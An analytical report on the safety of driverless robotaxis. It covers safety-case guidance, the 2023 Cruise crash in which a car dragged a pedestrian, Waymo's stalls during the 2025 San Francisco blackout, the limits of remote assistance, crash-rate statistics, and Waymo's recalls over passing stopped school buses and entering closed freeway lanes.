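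Marron and colleagues also suggested that cars copy other road users. If a car's lane is empty but the next one holds a long queue, the empty lane is probably blocked and the car should join the queue. A rule like this might have kept the Waymo car behind the patrol cars on Interstate 280, if it could see other drivers holding back. They illustrated their design proposals with examples but did not test them on a vehicle.

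No single response is safe everywhere.

| Response | How it can help | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Gives the sensors more time and shortens the braking distance | A following driver may hit the car on a fast road |
| Stop in the lane | Prevents the car from driving into anything | The car may block traffic or a fire engine |
| Pull over | Clears the lane | The car has to move through a scene it may have misunderstood |
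| Ask for help | Adds a person's judgement | The answer may be late or wrong |

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ranked its responses to malfunctions by how much driving ability the car had left. The car could finish its shift with a mild fault, would pull over with a worse one, and would stop quickly in its lane if the main driving system failed completely. The scheme is sensible for faults in the car, but a surprise can occur when every part is working.

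### The SACE argument for operating outside the designed conditions

Researchers at the University of York have written a reusable safety argument for a system that leaves the conditions it was designed for. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, divide the safety case into operation inside those conditions and operation outside them. The second part has three supporting claims, simplified here:

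```
CLAIM: The system remains sufficiently safe outside its
       defined operating conditions
 |
 |-- It is aware when it is leaving those conditions
 |     Evidence: how it detects the boundary; analysis of
 |               late, missed and false detections
 |
 |-- Its strategy keeps it sufficiently safe outside them
 |     Evidence: analysis of the hazards outside; tests
 |               of the strategy
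 |
 |-- It remains safe while crossing the boundary
       Evidence: a model of each transition, such as
                 handing control to a person
```

A car often cannot measure the boundary directly. In one of the guidance's examples, a car may drive only up to a certain intensity of rain, and its only rain sensor belongs to the automatic wipers. The wipers switch to rapid mode before the rain reaches the limit, so the engineers use that switch as the boundary, which leaves a safety margin. They must also check what happens if the car detects the boundary too late, misses it, reports it falsely or keeps switching between "inside" and "outside". The guidance requires them to deal with any of these errors that could be hazardous, but it does not set an acceptable error rate.

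Once a vehicle is outside the conditions it was designed for, the safest strategy may be to return to them, as when a submersible that has sunk too deep rises. This isn't always possible, for example when a car is caught in a sudden storm. Hawkins and colleagues therefore allow the strategy to be a set of behaviours, like a spacecraft's safe modes, which protect its power and communications. They warn that handing control to a person takes time. In one case they cite, drivers took around 35 seconds to steady a car's steering after taking control.

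The pattern adds claims about recognition and response to the safety case and requires evidence for them, but unlisted hazards remain a problem. Its second claim requires engineers to identify the hazardous scenarios outside the boundary, and Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that they can analyse only the conditions they can imagine. A surprise can also happen well inside the boundary. In the crash that ended Cruise's driverless service in California, the car was on a city street with a 25 mph limit, and the investigators did not mention the weather or light as a cause.

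### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Cruise (2024) published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from the report and the analysis. The times below are in seconds, measured from the robotaxi's first contact with the woman.

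| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The robotaxi's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman are consistent with a collision, but its software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph, in view of the robotaxi's camera |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
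| −0.25 | It commands steering and braking because something occupies the space ahead |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops, with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while it is still moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

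Whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her is disputed. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first impact. Koopman, citing a calculation elsewhere in Exponent's analysis, says that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided contact. Full braking had to begin within roughly 0.3 seconds, because she was about 6.6 metres away and a car travelling at 18.4 mph needs about 4.2 metres to stop when braking at 8 metres per second squared. Koopman's stronger point is that the car had been accelerating for several seconds towards a crosswalk where a pedestrian was stuck in traffic.

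The dragging was more clearly avoidable. Exponent's analysis traces it to the software mistaking the collision for a side impact. The woman was so close to the car that its laser scanners detected little more than her raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. After a side impact, it was programmed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map marked the lane's edge incorrectly, so the car moved.

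In the surprise branch of the safety case, the sub-claim that the vehicle recognises surprises failed first, because the software detected a collision but misjudged its type. The sub-claim that the response is safe then failed because the response depended on identifying the type correctly. Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed, so the sub-claim about malfunctions could have remained true.

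The more general checks worked better than the specific ones. The car braked because the space ahead was occupied, even though it was no longer tracking the woman as a pedestrian. It later stopped dragging her because one wheel was turning differently from the others, although the software never identified the cause. Koopman reports that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. But the wheel check triggered a stop only four seconds after the pullover began, and the car needed another three seconds to come to rest. A rule to stay still after hitting anything that might be a person would have been much faster and would not have required the software to locate her.

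Cruise changed the collision detection software and recalled all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that a car with the update would have remained stationary. It estimates that, without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 200 miles a day, that would be once every eight weeks to once every 17 months.

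A company can collect a lot of evidence about how its cars avoid pedestrians but have little direct evidence about what they do after hitting one, as was the case with Cruise. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, of which only five ended in a collision. Even if the cars had responded correctly after all five, this would have shown with 95% confidence only that the rate of incorrect responses was below 45%.

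### The San Francisco power failure of December 2025

Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier strandings may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane quickly. Koopman and Widen describe one mass stranding that people attributed to a phone network overloaded by a concert, although the concert was not on the street where the cars stopped. In 2024, they asked what would happen if a disaster cut communications or left traffic signals without power.

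On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and instructed its cars to pull over and park.

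City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, 2026). The city's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*), and one was on hold for 53 minutes (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). Waymo told a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

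Waymo had designed for a single dark traffic signal, so one alone was not a surprise, but the company had not prepared adequately for thousands at once. Each request for confirmation was cautious, and in a small power failure it would have delayed a car by a few seconds. When a shared cause affects many cars, their requests can overload the people who answer them.

Staffing figures show how quickly this can happen. In early 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Suppose that each car normally asks for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. The agents can give 140 answers a minute and receive only 50 requests. If a power failure makes 1,000 of the cars ask every five minutes instead, requests rise to about 233 a minute,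 and the queue at first grows by more than 90 cars a minute. (The request rates and answer time are invented.)

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That is fair to the driving software, which crossed thousands of dark signals. But the rule for when cars send requests was also part of the system's design, and Waymo responded by changing it. The company said it would give its cars information about regional power failures so they could proceed more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests in the next power failure, but it means relying more on the car's own software to decide when to proceed. It would help less in an earthquake, when requests might concern rubble, damaged roads or crowds.

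Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the company handles each car's request separately. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, officials and Waymo agreed at a hearing in March 2026 that the company relied too much on first responders to move disabled cars.

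In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman told Yoshida that a 98% success rate across 1,000 cars still leaves 20 in trouble. He proposed a full rehearsal in San Francisco, like the emergency exercise that American airports must hold every three years. A rehearsal could show whether the hotline works and how long it takes to clear a street, and a safety case could cite the results as evidence of how the cars would perform in a major emergency.

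### Koopman's four conditions for remote assistance

In his 2026 essay on edge cases, Koopman argues that robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without remote assistants, except within very narrow operating limits. He sets four conditions for using them safely:

- The car asks for help when it needs it.
- The assistant understands the situation.
- The assistant has enough time and control to resolve it.
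- The assistant's own dangerous mistakes are rare enough.

If every surprise needed a person's help and the four conditions failed independently, each would have to hold about 99.75% of the time for the car to handle 99% of surprises. In practice, one event can cause several of them to fail at once.

The Cruise car failed the first condition because it stopped for only a twentieth of a second before it began to pull over, without waiting for an answer. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision, even if it blocks the road.

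To meet the second condition, the assistant may need to see what happened before the request. A person on the ground could have tripped or been hit, and a "road closed" sign could be a quarter of a mile behind the car. The first video from Cruise's car lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. A longer one arrived three minutes later but did not include the dragging. The remote staff had also watched a live feed and apparently saw the car moving, but Cruise first classified the crash as minor. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that the company or its contractors did.

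Time, part of the third condition, includes both the delay on the data link and the time a person needs to understand the scene. Senator Markey's office collected these one-way delays from the companies:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case given |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US staff | 150 milliseconds | – |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 milliseconds | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
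| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | – |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the assistant, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora, Tesla | not provided | not provided |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond link delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. For advice, link delay is probably a smaller problem than the time a person needs to understand the scene. At 25 mph, a car travels about 3 metres in 300 milliseconds, but more than 200 metres in the 20 seconds that a person might need to understand a complicated scene. Remote assistance is therefore mainly useful to a car that has already stopped or slowed safely by itself. During the power failure, the queue for an assistant added minutes to these delays.

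Companies also give remote staff different amounts of control. Waymo (2026) describes their role as advice, and it told Markey in a letter that they "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, some US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but had done so only in training. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. More control lets a person clear a blocked road, but it also makes safety depend more on the data link and the person's skill.

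All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That would make the fourth condition much easier to meet, but a car cannot always do this. Koopman gives the example of a car that asks a person whether a traffic light is red because it cannot tell. If the person answers wrongly, the car has no better information on which to reject the answer. The National Transportation Safety Board has found that a Waymo car in service failed in a similar way, passing a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

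## What large robotaxi fleets have shown, 2025–2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo's safety data page. Under the failure-free mileage formula, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. At about four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would have passed that distance in early July. Its record is now long enough to compare well with human drivers' on injuries, but not yet on deaths. Over the same period, the cars kept passing stopped school buses and driving into closed freeway lanes, even after Waymo had updated the software to prevent it.

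### Waymo's crash record

In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published a comparison of 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same areas. They sorted the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, as Jang (2026) recounts in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. Waymo has since applied the same methods to a growing total of miles, which reached 170.7 million at the end of 2025 and 200 million in February 2026 (Jang, 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*).

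Waymo counts all its crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports that NHTSA requires. It takes the crash rate for human drivers from police records in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people don't report about 32% of these to the police.

| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
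|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals assume the human crash rate is known exactly, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not errors in the comparison.

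Waymo's rate of airbag crashes seems to have fallen as its fleet grew. An example on the same page uses an earlier total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The later total of 80 in 271.3 million miles is 0.29 per million, which implies a rate of about 0.23 over the 200 million miles in between. However, Waymo sometimes revises its methods, so part of this fall may come from a change in counting.

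### How far the record limits the risk of death

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, provides a suitable human rate. It counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles of human driving, excluding freeways, in the areas where Waymo operated, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. RAND's national figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about three deaths. The two estimates differ partly because the IIHS figure counts each vehicle, so a fatal collision between two cars counts twice.

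Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers the mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. Fatal crashes fall within its category for serious injury or death, so there can be no more than three, unless Waymo has been unable to get a police report for some crash. The conclusion depends heavily on the actual number of fatal crashes.

| Fatal crashes among the three | Highest rate consistent with the record, at 95% confidence (per 100 million miles) | Compared with the human rate |
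|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | half |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.8 times |
| 2 | 2.3 | about the same |
| 3 | 2.9 | 1.3 times |

With no fatal crashes, Waymo could say with 95% confidence that its cars are in fatal crashes at most half as often as human drivers. With two, it could not quite show that its cars match human drivers, even if another driver caused both crashes. The budget for surprises in the worked example allowed only one death per billion miles. At four million miles a week, the fleet would need about 14 years without a death to show that it met this limit.

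The injury record is better evidence about surprises than the deaths are. It counts serious crashes from every cause, including causes nobody had listed, and there were three, so unhandled surprises led to at most three. With 95% confidence, the rate of serious crashes from surprises was below about 2.9 per 100 million miles, compared with about 21 from all causes for human drivers. This limit holds even if the cars and the staff failed to notice most of the surprises.

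Waymo's crash record has gaps. It counts only crashes in which something touched a Waymo car, so it would not include harm from blocking a fire engine. It also combines many versions of the software and covers few citywide emergencies like the San Francisco power failure.

### How much depends on the human benchmark

Teoh and colleagues used a different method from Waymo's. They read the reports that companies had filed on 977 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

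The overall results agree, but results for individual cities differ widely. Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin, although the Austin figure rests on very few miles. They also found no clear improvement for cyclists. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but with only three crashes the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later, larger dataset shows 86% fewer crashes that injured a cyclist.

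The human rates differ even more. For San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains less than a third of the difference in ratio terms. Much of the rest probably comes from the weight Waymo gives to dense, crash-prone streets, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. This weighting is reasonable if Waymo's cars spend their time on those streets, but it makes the estimated benefit depend on a model.

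Waymo's injury crash rate across all its cities is 0.67 per million miles, 55% below even the lower IIHS figure of 1.49. This comparison disadvantages Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that a human driver might never have reported. The safety benefit on surface streets therefore looks real, but its size is less certain than the narrow intervals suggest.

Other critics object to using average human drivers as the benchmark. Streetsblog USA calls that bar "way too low" in *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. By Waymo's figures, a careful driver would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than average to match its cars. By the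 harsher comparison, the figure is 55%, which some careful drivers may well achieve.

Human drivers also tend to have older cars. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles, addressed this by comparing Waymo with drivers of recent models. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers. The injury figure is imprecise because Waymo had only two injury claims in total.

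In Jang's analysis of federal crash reports, 28% of driverless crashes injured somebody, compared with 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. Part of this difference arises because about half of the driverless cars had nobody inside who could be hurt. Among driverless cars carrying passengers, the share was 44%, so occupancy accounts for about 42% of the difference. Occupancy cannot explain Waymo's 82% reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag, because an airbag can deploy in an empty car.

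### Evidence from other companies

No other American operator has a comparable public record. Teoh and colleagues found that the others publish little or no mileage, and no national rule requires them to. They counted 53 incidents involving Zoox, ten of them serious enough that a person might have reported them. Without Zoox's mileage, nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate.

Jang compared the kinds of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. A car that is bad at stopping in time should run into the vehicle ahead relatively often. Human drivers hit another vehicle from behind about as often as another vehicle hits them. In the more serious driverless crashes, the automated car hit another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it. The ratio was similar with Waymo excluded, at 14 per 100, but the interval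 runs from 0 to 45 per 100. Most of the other driverless cars in that dataset belonged to Cruise, which stopped its driverless service in 2023.

Neither analysis gives a crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis, and American federal reports do not cover the services that Chinese companies run in China. The evidence for low average harm therefore covers only Waymo, and it may not apply to a company with different sensors, software or release rules.

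### Stopped school buses

Waymo's recall report, filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025, traces the school-bus failures to a software update. Waymo had designed its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no known trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could wrongly treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the way.

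| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet receives the new software |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then continues |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | All affected cars receive it |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

NHTSA acted after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus, close to students who were getting off. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely occurred. The school district in Austin listed 19. It asked Waymo to stop driving while its buses were picking up and dropping off children, and NHTSA asked the company whether it had done so. Waymo refused to suspend the service because it believed its software fixes were enough (Axios,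 *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The district had already reported five more incidents after the software update.

In the eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the repair, Waymo received 12 citations for this behaviour but reported no collisions. The problem continued after the update, and the NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route.

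On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the software update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The public filing omits the total number of incidents. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, though a car can pass a school bus illegally without anyone reporting it.

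The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. Suppose that the cars drove two million miles a week for the nine weeks before the repair and four million a week for 40 school weeks afterwards, or about nine times as far in total. The rate per mile would have fallen by nearly 90% if half of the incidents happened after the repair, but not at all if nine-tenths did. NHTSA presumably has the numbers to distinguish these cases, but the public does not.

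### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had three rounds of problems with freeway construction in 2026, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first two. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones that the road authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Some may have failed to recognise the construction zone, while others may have given too much priority to avoiding a different hazard.

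Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles and changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when a car might be in one. It also gave remote staff more ability to help. Freeway service began to return on 25 June, and four days later every driverless car had the update.

The third round began on 1 October. Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents by 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers. The last three apparently involved the cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. California's restriction took effect on 11 November. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the new incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway trips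 nationwide.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned closed lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for each recall, while some press reports gave 3,871, the figure for the June recall. Waymo had already updated the software for police signals but was still working on a lasting fix for closed lanes.

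The three rounds involved 24 known incidents, and 15 of them happened on three days. This clustering leaves staff little time to react after the first incident. It also means that a few months without incidents would be weak evidence that the next repair has worked. The incidents listed in the November recall began more than three months after freeway service had resumed.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents. If the incidents were independent, this shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 24% of such incidents end in a collision. Even a much lower percentage would be alarming, because there are workers on foot in the closed lanes.

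### Ordinary events and repeated failures

Like the Uber crash in Tempe, these failures are poor evidence for a heavy tail. School buses stop every school day, and highway departments plan many lane closures weeks ahead.

| Event | How ordinary it is | What happened after Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | Happens every school day | Incidents continued, and NHTSA is investigating |
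| Closed freeway lanes | Routine, often planned in advance | Incidents returned twice |
| Police directing traffic by hand | Common at crashes and large events | Too soon to tell |
| Flooded fast road | Rare in most places, but affects many cars at once | Waymo gave every car an interim remedy in May 2026 |
| Police traffic break | Unfamiliar to many drivers | Waymo stopped freeway trips |

Of the five, only the traffic break and perhaps the flood resemble the rare surprises Koopman had in mind. Rare surprises may still be important. The public and regulators notice when a common situation causes repeated failures, but a thousand rare situations might each cause a single odd event that nobody connects with the others.

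The last sub-claim in the surprise branch of the safety case was that engineers fix each kind of surprise before it recurs and causes harm. Nobody has reported a collision in the school-bus or autumn closed-lane cases, so the sub-claim may still be literally true. But the evidence for it was supposed to include checks that each repair had worked, and those checks failed. Waymo had known about closed lanes since April, so a car that entered one in October had a known shortcoming that the company believed it had repaired, and was no longer meeting a surprise.

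When judging whether repairs are timely, it is better to count incidents by outcome, such as "the car passes a stopped school bus", than by cause. Children face the same danger whatever the cause, and counting by cause would let a company describe every recurrence as a new problem. A company could object that the later incidents had different causes. In at least one of the school-bus cases after the update, the car relied on wrong information from a remote assistant, which is unrelated to making way for priority vehicles. In Phoenix the cars missed signs, and in the Bay Area they drove between cones. Engineers still need to separate these causes to repair them.

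The school-bus case also shows how an update can invalidate earlier evidence. The feature for making way and the new prediction method may each have looked acceptable when engineers tested them separately, but the combination was dangerous. The problem appeared in a fleet that had passed 100 million miles two months earlier.

### Does a low average settle the matter?

Waymo describes its recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Its strongest argument is that, by its own figures, a fleet driving four million miles a week has about 12 fewer injury crashes in that time than human drivers would have had. Taking all the cars off the road because of violations that have hurt nobody could therefore cause more harm than it prevents, at least if their passengers went back to ordinary cars.

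In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues that low average risk is necessary but not sufficient. He imagines a country where automated cars reduce road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on school crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights. He calls such a concentration of harm or dangerous incidents a "risk hot spot" and gives construction zones and flooded roads as real examples.

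He would therefore replace the single average with several requirements, all of which a car must meet. These include positive risk balance and absence of unreasonable risk. The car should also obey road rules unless there is good reason not to, avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver would, and not shift risk onto a group such as pedestrians.

Some of Koopman's case concerns what the public will accept rather than what is safe. People might reject a technology that would save many lives because its failures look reckless. But the hot spots also matter because they can warn of possible deaths that are not yet in the injury statistics, as when a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus. At Waymo's present mileage, one or two deaths would change what can be concluded from its record.

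His approach would have a serious drawback if breaking any one requirement meant grounding the whole fleet, but regulators can usually choose a narrower response. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating just during certain times of day, and California restricted only freeway driving. Either measure removes much of the specific danger while keeping most of the benefit that Waymo measures.

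According to its data page, Waymo relies on its safety case and release criteria to decide whether its cars are safe enough. It uses crash statistics to check the safety case and criteria after launch, not as proof that the cars are safe enough. This position is closer to Koopman's than the public argument suggests. Cars with the June remedy passed Waymo's review and still entered closed lanes, so the repeated failures are evidence about how well the criteria work.

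The 95% reduction in serious crashes does not show how safe Waymo's cars are on freeways, because it covers surface streets only. Waymo has not driven far enough on freeways to make a comparison there. When California issued its order, there was therefore no strong published freeway record to weigh against the few alarming incidents. The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. According to KQED, the order covers testing as well as passenger service, so Waymo will have to gather most of its new evidence from simulation, test tracks and freeways in other states.
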